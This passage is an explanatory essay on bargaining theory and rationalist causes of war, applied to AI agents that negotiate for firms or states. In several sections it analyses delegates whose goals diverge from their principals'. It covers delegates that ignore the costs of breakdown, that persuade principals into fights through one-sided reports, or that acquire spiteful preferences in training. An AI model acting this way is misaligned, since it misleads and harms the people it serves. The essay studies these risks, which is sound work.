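# Rationalist causes of war and AI agents that bargain for people

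## Why rational parties fight when a settlement would leave both better off

A rationalist explanation for war describes how parties that think clearly and pursue their own interests can end up in a fight that leaves all of them worse off than a deal would have. It belongs to bargaining theory, the part of economics and political science that studies how people with partly opposed interests divide something between them. The standard statement is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the American political scientist James Fearon. The article is about states and armies, but very little of its logic depends on them, and researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Firms are beginning to let such agents bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines agents built on large language models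 (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as negotiators in supply chains, where bargaining badly causes costly delays.

The principal is the person, firm or state that hands over the bargaining, and the delegate is the AI agent that bargains on the principal's behalf. To judge whether delegates make breakdowns more likely, one first has to know why bargaining breaks down between parties that would rather settle. This literature usually calls such a breakdown a "war", meaning any conflict whose outcome every party likes less than some settlement that was available. A lawsuit that goes to trial can be a war in this sense, and so can a strike or a merger that collapses after a year of fees.

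### The bargaining range

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the puzzle using a pie that shrinks because fighting destroys things. There should usually be some way to divide the larger pie before fighting that gives each side more than it will have afterwards. The puzzle is why the two sides don't agree on that division instead of fighting.

Parties may fight because their leaders are foolish, or because the people who order wars rarely die in them. Fearon thinks both explanations matter a good deal in practice, but he sets them aside to ask whether war could happen even between parties that reason well and suffer the harms of war themselves.

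In his model, two parties, A and B, dispute a stake of size 1, such as a piece of territory. Let x be the share that goes to A, so that B keeps 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both greater than zero and measured on the same scale as the stake.

War is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA, to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A does better from a settlement than from war whenever x is greater than p − cA. B does better whenever 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. So both sides prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to war. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever that total is greater than zero.

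Fearon illustrates this with two people who have $100 to split. They can agree on a division, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, and every whole-dollar split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting. In the symbols above, p is 0.5, both costs are 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The range is $40 wide, which equals the total they would spend on fighting.

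If A is much stronger, with an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B. The range then runs from $60 to $100, which still leaves $40 of room for a settlement. Relative strength determines how much each side gets, but it is not on its own a reason to fight. The costs also depend on how much each side cares about the stake. Because cA and cB are measured against the value of winning, a party with little interest in the stake has a high cost of war even if the fighting would be cheap in money.

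Two sides can each expect to gain more from a war than they would lose and still do better by settling. In the $100 example, each side expects to gain $30 by fighting, but a settlement could give both more. Expected gains are a popular explanation for war, but they don't explain why the sides fight instead of settling. Anarchy, another popular explanation, is also insufficient on its own. The absence of any authority above states that could stop them explains why they are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when a better deal is available.

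Lawsuits work the same way. Suppose a plaintiff sues for $100,000 and has an even chance of winning at trial, and each side would spend $20,000 on lawyers. On average, a trial would gain the plaintiff $30,000 and cost the defendant $70,000, so both would do better with any settlement between those figures. Fearon notes that his analysis parallels work in law and economics on why some disputes go to trial when most could settle.

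### What the range depends on

Fearon needs three assumptions to guarantee that the range exists, and he thinks none of them is particularly strong.

There must be one true probability that A would win. The two sides may estimate it differently, but rational parties know that differing estimates can't both be right. They therefore know that there is a range of settlements both would prefer to fighting, even when they don't know where that range lies.

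The argument assumes that neither side has a taste for risk, meaning that each likes a certain half of the stake at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. If both strictly dislike risk, there are settlements they prefer to war even when war costs nothing. If both like to gamble, there may be no settlement that both prefer, even when war is costly. Suppose that each party in the $100 example values a share x at x², so that half the money is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. War is still worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each, but an even split is now worth 0.25. Each would need about 55 percent of the money to prefer settling, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and doubts that many have existed, with Hitler as a possible exception, because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. This reason applies less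 obviously to an AI delegate, whose appetite for risk would come from its training and instructions.

Finally, the stake has to be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the range.

Under those assumptions, an explanation of war must show what stops the parties from finding a settlement in the range, or from agreeing on it once they have found it.

### Private information and the reason to misstate it

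Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve and the other side does not. It can hide the range completely. In the $100 example, if each side feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. The range can be hidden even when neither side is certain. With costs of $20 each, this happens once the two estimates of victory add up to 140 percent, for instance when each side puts its chances at 70 percent.

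Lack of information doesn't fully explain why the parties fought, because both would have gained by sharing what they knew. Fearon thinks most accounts of miscalculated wars overlook this. He borrows a principle from the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same probability. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and each also knows that its own estimate rests on only part of the evidence. By pooling what they know, they would arrive at a single estimate, see the range, and save $40. So "the cause of war cannot be simply lack of information", and an explanation must also say what kept the parties from sharing it.

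The parties can't resolve their uncertainty about how hard each would fight just by telling each other, because each also wants a good deal. Suppose B can announce how hard it would fight without giving anything up to do so. If A made smaller demands on hearing a tough announcement, then every B would make one, including a B that would fold at once. A knows this and ignores whatever B says. Fearon proves a version of this for his model: such announcements don't change the risk of war as long as A does not pick its demand at random.

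Fearon's main historical case is July 1914. On the 18th, the German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing.

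Parties have reasons to hide strength as well as to exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how good its own army had become. Sharing this information might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

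Uncertainty about what an opponent will accept leads to fighting because a party that never risks refusal has to offer every opponent what the toughest possible one would require. It usually does better by offering somewhat less and accepting some chance of a fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes this choice as a trade-off in which asking for more raises the risk of refusal.

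Scholars dispute how much real conflict this explains. When each side has private information about its strength, rational leaders should take an adversary's firmness as a sign that they are less likely to win. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case of leaders doing this, though they often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He allows that limits on reasoning may be a more important source of disagreement about strength than military secrets. Powell objects that some wars last too long for uncertainty to explain. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. He also cites Britain in 1939, which became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a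 settlement more likely.

### Promises that will not hold, and stakes that will not divide

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a settlement to fighting but can't secure one because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave each other alone than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly once is dead. A similar problem may have contributed to the Winter War. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns could have spared the islands, but they didn't trust Stalin not to use the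 improved position to demand more.

A stake is indivisible if one side must get all of it and the other none. If the $100 were a single object that nobody could sell or share, the party left with nothing would rather fight for an expected $30. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains much. Most disputes involve several issues, the winner can compensate the loser with money or a concession on another issue, and the parties can take turns or draw lots. When leaders do none of this, he suspects that domestic politics or some other obstacle outside the object itself is the reason. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, since a lottery would suit both sides if the loser could be trusted to honour it. The *Conflict* section of the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* still includes indivisibility among the factors that might push AI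 agents towards conflict, along with power shifts and information problems.

### Failing to settle on the same settlement

The bargaining range contains many settlements, and the two sides rank them in opposite orders. Fearon assumes that rational parties who can reach a good outcome will coordinate on one. He considers a case where neither state would attack on its own but each would attack if it expected the other to, and he calls it farfetched that they would fail to resolve it by talking.

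Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, drop this assumption. They ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, would fight even though fighting harms it. They keep private information and commitment problems from Fearon's list and add miscoordination. They count an agent as rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, so two rational agents can still be mistaken about each other's plans.

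In the $100 example, suppose each side must choose between demanding $65 and proposing an even split, at the same time and with no chance to revise. If only one demands $65, the other gives way and takes $35. If both propose the even split, each gets $50. If both demand $65, they fight, and each ends up with $30 on average. Compared with proposing the even split, a side gains $15 by demanding $65 if the other proposes the split, and loses $5 if the other also demands $65. Demanding $65 is therefore better on average for anyone who thinks the other side is less than 75 percent likely to do the same. Two parties who each put that chance at one half will both demand $65 and fight, even though neither has misjudged the other's strength and both would have kept their word.

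Fearon's dismissal does not fully apply to this case. In his example, both states want the same outcome, peace, and only need reassurance. Here they want different settlements, and talking gives each another chance to insist on its own. But this case depends on neither side being able to back down from its opening demand, and human negotiators usually can. How serious the problem is for delegates will depend a lot on whether they can bind themselves to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

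Two sides can settle more easily if one settlement stands out, so that each side expects the other to expect it. Game theorists call such a settlement a focal point. An even split is an obvious candidate when the two sides are dividing $100. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, worries that humans and hostile AI systems would have few focal points. Agreements to spare cities or civilians depend on both sides having cities and civilians, and an AI might have neither. AI agents that bargain for people over prices or borders should find focal points more easily, since they can use whatever conventions those people already share.

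Clifton and colleagues claim that their list of causes is complete, a few implausible cases aside. Their argument, which they describe as informal, begins with agents that know everything about one another. Suppose such agents can make promises conditional on each other's promises and can use a joint lottery. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and others implies that any efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure alone is then available in equilibrium, a state in which no agent gains by changing course alone. So if conflict is unavoidable, the agents must be unable to make such promises or to use such a lottery. When agents are uncertain about each other, private information becomes another possible cause. In the remaining cases, a good equilibrium exists but the agents miss it, either because they settle into a bad one or because they guess wrong about each other.

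Indivisible stakes are hard to place in this scheme. Clifton and colleagues say in one place that a fight over such a stake isn't inefficient, because no settlement exists that both sides would prefer, but in their appendix they list indivisible stakes among the causes of inefficient conflict. Which view is right seems to depend largely on whether a lottery that nobody can enforce counts as an available settlement.

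### Preferences that shrink the range

The explanations so far cover why parties fail to reach a settlement within the range, taking their preferences as given. Some preferences, such as a taste for risk, make the range itself smaller. Clifton and colleagues call these conflict-prone preferences and focus mostly on two others, spite and unforgivingness. An unforgiving party is disposed to go on punishing its opponent indefinitely when it doesn't get the settlement it wanted.

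*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences, which means the agent wants to frustrate them as an end in itself. An agent that punishes cheats to deter cheating is not spiteful in this sense.

Spite narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If each party in the $100 example loses 50 cents' worth of satisfaction for every dollar the other side gets, then fighting, which leaves each with $30 on average, feels like $30 − $15 = $15. A settlement that gives A x dollars feels to A like x − 0.5 × (100 − x), which exceeds 15 only when x is above about $43. The same holds for B's share, so the range shrinks from $40 wide to about $13. If each side minds the other's dollar as much as it values its own, no settlement is better than fighting for both. Clifton and colleagues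 think that preferences this extreme are unlikely. They are concerned about milder versions, which leave less room for error when there is also private information or a commitment problem.

If only A is spiteful, the bargaining range runs from about $43 to $70. Spite raises the least that A will accept by $13, so B has to offer more if it knows this. A little spite can therefore get A a better settlement, provided that it doesn't cause a fight.

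Training could make AI agents spiteful by accident. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, describes a tournament in which players can sometimes make an opponent lose 100 points, undetected and without losing any themselves. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this. But if the prize depends on final ranking, a player should always do it, and should even give up a few of its own points for the chance. Clifton and colleagues see the same pressure in any training process that selects the agents that do best relative to their opponents.

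*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the Center on Long-Term Risk's introduction to the series that includes Clifton and colleagues' analysis, concludes that credible commitment and disclosure cannot by themselves solve either miscoordination or conflict-prone preferences. For example, two spiteful agents may understand each other perfectly and still find little to agree on.

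Experiments have begun to test whether current LLM agents keep retaliating against opponents. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) scripted a betrayal by an agent's opponent in the sixth round of a game. The agent retaliated at once, then returned to cooperation in the next round after the opponent made a conciliatory move. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studied a game in which players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish one another. The punishment an agent received in one round barely predicted the punishment it dealt in the next, with a correlation between −0.13 and +0.12 at every model size. These results suggest that endless punishment is not the default for agents of this kind, though a single scripted betrayal is thin evidence.

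## First step: establish whose interests and costs the delegate acts on

Fearon's model treats each side as a single actor that decides whether to fight and bears the costs if it does. When a delegate makes that decision, its principal still bears the costs. One therefore has to find out what the delegate is trying to achieve, and how far that differs from what its principal wants, before asking what it might hide or whether its promises will be kept.

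### Who pays when talks fail

In the $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to a principal who counts the $20 fee. Suppose A scores its delegate only on the money the delegate brings in and pays the fee from another budget. Fighting is now worth $50 to the delegate, so it will reject settlements between $30 and $50 that A would prefer to fighting. The bargaining range shrinks from $40 to $20. If B scores its delegate the same way, the range shrinks to a single point, the even split. The width of the range equals the sum of the costs that the delegates count, regardless of what the principals pay.

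The delegate's choices also depend heavily on how its score treats failed talks. If a failure counts as zero, the delegate prefers any deal to none, and it would take $5 when A could have expected $30 from fighting. If the score averages only closed deals, the delegate does best by walking away from any offer below its average so far. A firm could adopt either rule without noticing that it changes how often talks break down. Writing the costs into the delegate's instructions may not fix this, because a delegate whose training rewarded only good terms may give those instructions little weight.

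The principal may not bear the full cost of a conflict either. A strike also hurts a firm's customers and suppliers. A company that rents out delegates might take a cut of every settlement and pay nothing towards a trial. A delegate can be entirely loyal to a principal who ignores such losses.

Whether AI delegates are worse in this respect depends on what they replace. Human negotiators also have mixed incentives. A lawyer who bills by the hour, for example, earns more from a trial than from an early settlement. If an AI system only advises, a person still makes the decision, and the system's bias does harm only by changing what that person believes. Game theorists have shown that advice nobody can check carries less information the further the adviser's preferences are from the listener's, so someone who knows about the bias should discount the advice. One system could also serve both sides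 by looking at their limits and proposing a settlement directly, but somebody would have to decide how much weight it gives to each side.

### Leaders who gain more than they risk

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) models what happens when the person who decides on war has a different stake in it from the country. In the model, war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner then takes a fraction G of the loser's. A leader's political bias, B, is the share of the country's gains the leader would receive divided by the share of its wealth the leader has at risk. An unbiased leader has a B of 1 and weighs gains against losses as the country would. A dictator who keeps most of the plunder has a B above 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a B below 1.

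Let p be the country's chance of winning, w its wealth and v its rival's wealth. If nobody offers a payment to prevent it, the leader wants war when

B × p × G × v > (C + (1 − p) × G) × w.

The left side is the expected gain multiplied by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one of their examples, both countries have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The left side is then 20 × B and the right side is 30, so any leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to attack. The country would lose 10 on average, because it is equally likely to win or lose 40 and the destruction costs it 10 either way.

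The other country can try to buy peace. If its leader is unbiased, it would pay up to 10, the expected cost of the war. A leader with a bias of 2 will accept 5, and one with a bias of 3 needs the full 10. If the bias is above 3, no payment satisfies both leaders and they fight, even though both know the odds and could sign an enforceable treaty. Fearon's list omits this cause because he assumed that each side decides as one. If both leaders are unbiased, they never fight, provided they can make payments and the recipient can commit to keeping the peace. Jackson and Morelli call this the "unbiased peace" and offer it as one reason why democracies rarely fight each other. Their condition for a successful payment also implies that one side's caution can make up for the other's bias. With enforceable payments, the countries can avoid war whenever the two biases multiply to 1 or less.

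A delegate whose score counts its winnings but not the fees is an extreme case of a biased leader. In the earlier game, each side either demands $65 or proposes an even split. A principal who expects the other side to demand $65 would rather give way and get $35 than fight, which is worth $30. A delegate that ignores the fee values the fight at $50, so it demands $65 whatever it expects the other side to do. Two such delegates always fight, and their principals average $30 each instead of the $50 they would get from an even split.

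### Choosing a tough delegate on purpose

Such a bias might be an accident of how someone set up the scoring, but a principal can also want it. Jackson and Morelli ask which leader an unbiased citizen would choose. If countries cannot pay each other, the citizen chooses an unbiased leader, because the only decision is whether to fight and an unbiased leader would make it as the citizen would. Once payments are possible, a biased leader can extract them from the other country, which can give the citizen a reason to choose one.

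The table applies their model, with the same numbers, to a choice between an unbiased leader and one who has a bias of 2.5 and will accept a payment of 8 to keep the peace. Each cell gives country 1's average wealth, then country 2's.

| | Country 2 picks bias 1 | Country 2 picks bias 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 picks bias 1 | 100, 100 | 92, 108 |
| Country 1 picks bias 2.5 | 108, 92 | 90, 90 |

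Each country does best by choosing the tough leader if the other does not. If both do, they go to war and end up with 90 each. Jackson and Morelli compare this to the game of hawk and dove, in which aggression is the better choice only against someone who backs down. They prove that in every peaceful equilibrium of their general model at least one country has a biased leader. If one country chooses first, it gets the peaceful outcome it likes best, which suggests that principals may hurry to choose tough delegates before their rivals do. *Political Bias and War* also finds equilibria in which both countries choose very biased leaders and fight, each because it expects the other to do so, though Jackson and Morelli consider these less reasonable. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to long-serving leaders and concludes that a country able to select its leader will always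 choose one biased towards war.

A country that knows what each side would gain or lose from war can choose a leader just tough enough to get paid. Uncertainty makes this riskier. Suppose the winner will take either 40 percent or 60 percent of the loser's wealth, and country 1 must choose its leader before it knows which. A leader with a bias of 2 keeps the peace in both cases and brings in 5 if the spoils are low or 10 if they are high. A leader with a bias of 3 brings in 10 if the spoils are low, but goes to war if they are high. If there is a 90 percent chance that the spoils will be low, the tougher leader gains the country 8 on average and the safer one 5.5. Country 1 therefore does better with the tougher leader, despite the 10 percent chance of war, and this holds as long as the chance of low spoils is above 80 percent. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties can indirectly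 cause war, because they make it worthwhile to choose leaders who can extract payments.

The economist Thomas Schelling had described a similar tactic in everyday bargaining. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not be believed, since suing could cost more than it recovers. An insurance company will face thousands of later claims and needs a reputation for going to court, so its threats are more believable. By leaving the matter to the insurer, the driver gets a negotiator with more reason to sue.

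AI delegates make this tactic easier. A country has to find a hawkish leader and live with the result, whereas a firm may only need to change a few lines of its delegate's instructions. But instructions that are easy to change are also hard for the other side to believe. A tough delegate gets better offers only if the other side knows beforehand that it is tough. Otherwise, it turns down offers the principal would have accepted and gains nothing in return. So the tactic should tempt principals most when they can show the other side their delegate's instructions and can't easily change them afterwards.

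### Measuring loyalty and cooperation separately

A delegate can fail its principal by pursuing the wrong goal, or it can pursue the right goal and get a bad result because of how it deals with the other delegate. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, distinguish these two problems. A delegation game consists of two games with the same possible actions, one with the agents' payoffs and one with the principals'. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

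They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposed.
- *Individual capability* is the least share of the available gain that an agent secures for itself, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment* is the degree to which the agents' preferences match their combined welfare, with more weight on agents that have more at stake.
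- *Collective capability* concerns the gap between the worst equilibrium, where each agent looks only after itself, and the best outcome available. It is the share of that gap that the agents manage to close together.

To compute individual alignment, one puts the principal's and the delegate's payoffs on a common scale, because multiplying every payoff by ten or adding a constant doesn't change what anyone prefers. One then measures the distance between the two sets, halves it and subtracts the result from 1. For example, the principal of the delegate that ignores the fee values the four outcomes of the $65 game at $50, $65, $35 and $30. The delegate agrees on the first three but values the fight at $50. With the scaling that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, its alignment is about 0.66. It misjudges only one outcome in four, but when both delegates make this mistake, a fight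 is certain. The measure gives weight to every outcome, including ones that rational agents would never reach, because its designers wanted to keep what agents prefer separate from how well they play. Someone choosing a delegate with a good overall score could therefore miss a serious error about the cost of a breakdown.

Perfectly loyal delegates may still do badly in the same game. In one equilibrium, each demands $65 three times out of four, so they fight 56 percent of the time and each principal gets $38.75 on average, compared with a best available average of $50. With a collective capability of 0, the delegates might do no better than $38.75. With 0.5 they would average at least about $44, and with 1 they would reach $50.

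Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger. Some games between two loyal and individually capable agents have only one equilibrium, and it wastes nearly everything the principals could have had. Suppose, in a prisoner's dilemma, that two principals get 99 each if both delegates keep a deal and 1 each if both cheat, while a delegate that cheats alone gets 100 for its principal and leaves the other with nothing. Each delegate gets more for its principal by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and each principal gets 1 instead of 99. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical, if the game has enough actions.

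Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, which is the gap between the best average payoff open to them and the average they get. In simplified form it reads:

principals' loss ≤ misalignment + r × (mistakes + missed cooperation) + unequal weighting.

Misalignment is the sum of how far each agent's preferences depart from its principal's, weighted by how much the principal has at stake. Mistakes are what the agents lose by responding imperfectly to each other, and missed cooperation is the part of the gap that their collective capability does not close. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. Unequal weighting arises because an agent may pursue its principal's preferences more or less intensely than the principal feels them. If one agent treats its principal's stake as ten times larger than it is, a plan that maximises the two agents' combined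 payoff will favour that principal. No change to the plan could help one principal without hurting the other, but the principals' combined payoff may still be lower than it could be. A single system that serves both principals would face the same difficulty when deciding whose gains to count for more.

The theorem shows what would guarantee a good result, and the actual loss can be far below the upper bound. In some games, even slight mistakes by individual agents take them from an ideal outcome almost to the worst one. Sourbut and colleagues add that such mistakes do much less harm in many games of interest.

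Their experiments used randomly generated games and no real AI systems. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each step, they averaged the results of 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they think is because coordinating is easy in small games. The overall pattern held in games with up to a thousand outcomes, although the ceiling became looser.

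In 100 random games of various sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate from samples of play than capability was. To tell individual from collective capability, an observer has to see the agents act both alone and together, so a firm that tests its delegate only in isolation will learn little about how it works with other firms' delegates.

For someone worried about costly conflict, the framework has two gaps. Collective capability measures only how well the agents did together, so a principal can't tell from a low score whether the problem was private information or a promise nobody trusted. The framework also takes the agents as given, leaving out how one principal's choice of agent affects another principal's choice. Jackson and Morelli's model suggests that the choice of agent can by itself cause conflict.

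### Does loyalty to many principals breed conflict?

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseer wants. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, a forum post about existential risk, argues that achieving intent alignment would still leave people in danger. People want incompatible things, so systems aligned with different people will have incompatible aims. These systems will also act far too quickly for courts, elections and other human procedures to settle their disputes, so conflicts are likely to escalate out of control. The post adds that no AI could settle them either, because the people affected would not accept its authority.

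The first part of this argument proves little, because lawyers are loyal to clients with opposed aims and most disputes between those clients still settle. Every bargaining model starts from opposed aims, including models in which the parties never fight. The argument therefore depends mostly on its claim about speed, which concerns future systems and has no experimental support. That claim also assumes that agents too fast for human courts could not agree on terms just as quickly.

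One reply is that loyal delegates inherit their principals' wish to avoid costs. If A would hate a trial, a delegate that cares about what A wants will try hard to avoid one. The unbiased peace is a formal version of this reply, since a perfectly loyal delegate is an unbiased leader. But that result also depends on enforceable agreements and on both sides knowing the odds, so loyalty removes the bias but not the other causes of conflict.

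Clifton and colleagues, in the series published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argue that loyalty isn't enough. They focus on unendorsed conflict, which is conflict that the principal, on reflection, would not have approved of when deploying the delegate. The timing matters because the principal's judgement can get worse after deployment. If a delegate gradually persuades its principal through one-sided reports that a fight is necessary, the principal's later approval doesn't make the fight endorsed.

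They argue that two things must go wrong before loyal delegates end up in such a conflict. First, a delegate must either lack some ability needed for cooperation, such as a way to make believable promises, or misunderstand what its principal wants. It may misjudge how bad the principal thinks a given conflict would be, or how the principal would want to think through a hard bargaining problem. Second, consulting the principal must fail to prevent the conflict. A loyal delegate should ask before doing anything irreversible, but asking may come too late if the principal has already committed to a design that can't prove what it knows or bind itself to a promise. A catastrophe could also leave the principal unable to step in.

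Clifton and colleagues see a case for some early research on avoiding conflict, partly because delegates could make bad commitments before anyone has asked loyal, highly capable AI assistants for help. Some people would postpone the whole problem because they think such assistants could later do the research much faster. Clifton and colleagues accept that this prospect should change which questions researchers work on now.

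It is hard to say how much of the danger comes from risks that principals would not endorse. A principal might knowingly accept a 10 percent chance of a fight in return for better terms, as country 1 does in the uncertainty example. If the fight comes, the delegate has still done what its principal wanted, so a more loyal delegate would not have prevented it. More loyal delegates would probably prevent many of the fights caused by bad scoring rules, which may be more common while firms are still learning how to instruct delegates.

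### What shared defaults would change

Developers could instead give every delegate rules that its principal can't override, such as counting the principal's full costs of a breakdown. In Jackson and Morelli's example, this would hold both countries to a bias of 1, and each would end up with 100 without any payment or war. The principal could no longer choose a tough delegate to extract concessions. A union, for example, couldn't use the AI equivalent of a negotiator known to enjoy strikes.

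The default has to cover both sides. If it applies only to country 1, country 2 can choose a leader with a bias of 2.5 and collect 8. A principal who expects this has reason to look for a delegate without the default, and any developer willing to sell one would have customers.

A default that sets the terms of a settlement restricts principals more than one that requires delegates to count the costs of fighting in full. A rule that delegates always split the stake evenly would prevent fights between equals. But if A has an 80 percent chance of winning the $100, fighting is worth $60 to it after costs, so A would do better to fight than to use a delegate that accepts $50. If the delegate only had to count costs in full, A could still insist on at least $60.

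*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* goes furthest, proposing to align AI with society through values and dispute procedures that humans alone control. It notes that the United States already has well-developed procedures of this kind. They help with disputes between people or firms under one legal system, but much less with disputes between states, which have no common authority to defer to. A reader who replied to the post agreed that alignment with societal values is important but would not dismiss intent alignment. The two are easier to combine than the post suggests, because a delegate can take its goals from its principal and still stay within the legal limits that apply to everyone.

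A milder default would require a delegate to consult its principal before ending talks for good. This directly targets unendorsed conflict and leaves the principal in charge of the terms. But it slows the delegate down and weakens any threat to walk away, because the other side knows that a person may still change the decision.

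## Second step: find what each delegate hides or misstates

A delegate that counts every cost its principal would bear can still end up in a fight, because it doesn't know how much the other side would give up to avoid one. Suppose A's delegate makes one final demand, which B must accept or fight over. Both sides agree that A would win with probability p = 0.5, and fighting would cost A 0.1 of the stake. B's cost is either 0.1 (tough) or 0.3 (soft). B knows which it is, while A knows only that B is tough with probability q.

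### Asking for more and risking a fight

A tough B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it accepts any demand up to 0.6. A soft B expects only 0.2 and accepts any demand up to 0.8. A can therefore demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 0.8 instead, it gets 0.8 from a soft B and a fight worth 0.4 with a tough one. On average the larger demand is worth

0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.8 − 0.4q.

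This is more than 0.6 whenever q is below 0.5. If q is 0.3, A expects 0.68 from the larger demand and makes it, and a fight follows 30 percent of the time even though nobody has miscalculated. A knows that a tough B would have settled at 0.6 and that a fight would waste 0.2 of the stake, but the extra 0.2 it gets from a soft B is worth the risk. A demand between 0.6 and 0.8 would be worse than demanding 0.8, since a tough B would still refuse it and a soft B would have conceded more.

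Fearon proves a more general version, in which B's cost can take any value in a range. Under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's cost is small enough. For example, if B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, A does best by demanding 0.65, which leads to a fight 37.5 percent of the time.

Suppose A's delegate counts a cost of only 0.02 for fighting, perhaps because A pays the legal fees from another budget. A fight is then worth 0.48 to the delegate, the larger demand is worth 0.8 − 0.32q, and the cutoff for q rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If q is 0.6, the delegate demands 0.8 because it expects 0.608 from doing so. Its principal averages only 0.56 and ends up in a fight 60 percent of the time. A delegate that counted the full cost would have demanded 0.6, which B was certain to accept. If B's cost can instead lie anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the change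 is less abrupt, and the risk of a fight rises from 37.5 to 47.5 percent.

### Why B can't just say that it is tough

A learns nothing when B says it is tough, because every B has a reason to say so. Here, a soft B that passed for tough would keep 0.4 instead of 0.2, so A ignores the claim and still demands 0.8. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff, it binds nobody and it can't be checked.

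Fearon's proof covers every case except the one where A picks its demand at random. He suspects that A would never do this in equilibrium, but he has not been able to show it. He also notes that talk can help in some other kinds of bargaining, for instance by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously.

A signal is informative only if a soft B would lose more than it gains by sending it, and here it would gain 0.2. States signal by building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public promises that would be embarrassing to break. A delegate might file a lawsuit or stop deliveries. But many of these signals work because they make a fight more likely, which a tough party fears less than a soft one does. Fearon concludes that costly signals don't in general remove the risk of war and can even increase it. In the example, a tough B would not send a costly signal,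 because A makes the final demand and, once convinced that B is tough, would ask for 0.6. That leaves a tough B with the same 0.4 that it expects from fighting.

Repeated dealings can make a party's claims more believable, since a party caught bluffing would be believed less next time. They can also give a party a reason to fight, and Fearon mentions small nations that fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subdue. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart has used negotiating agents for contracts with thousands of suppliers. If a delegate with that many counterparts refuses one supplier and the others hear about it, the reputation for toughness might be worth more than the lost contract.

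Hiding one's own position can also make it harder to learn the other side's. In July 1914, the German chancellor concealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans against Serbia, partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. The British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning, and by then backing down had become harder. A mandate that forbids a delegate to reveal its aims could likewise stop it from asking the question that would prevent a fight.

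### A limit on every bargaining procedure

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a limit on what any bargaining procedure can achieve, including procedures less crude than a final demand. The result applies even if both delegates report their limits privately to a neutral program that proposes a settlement.

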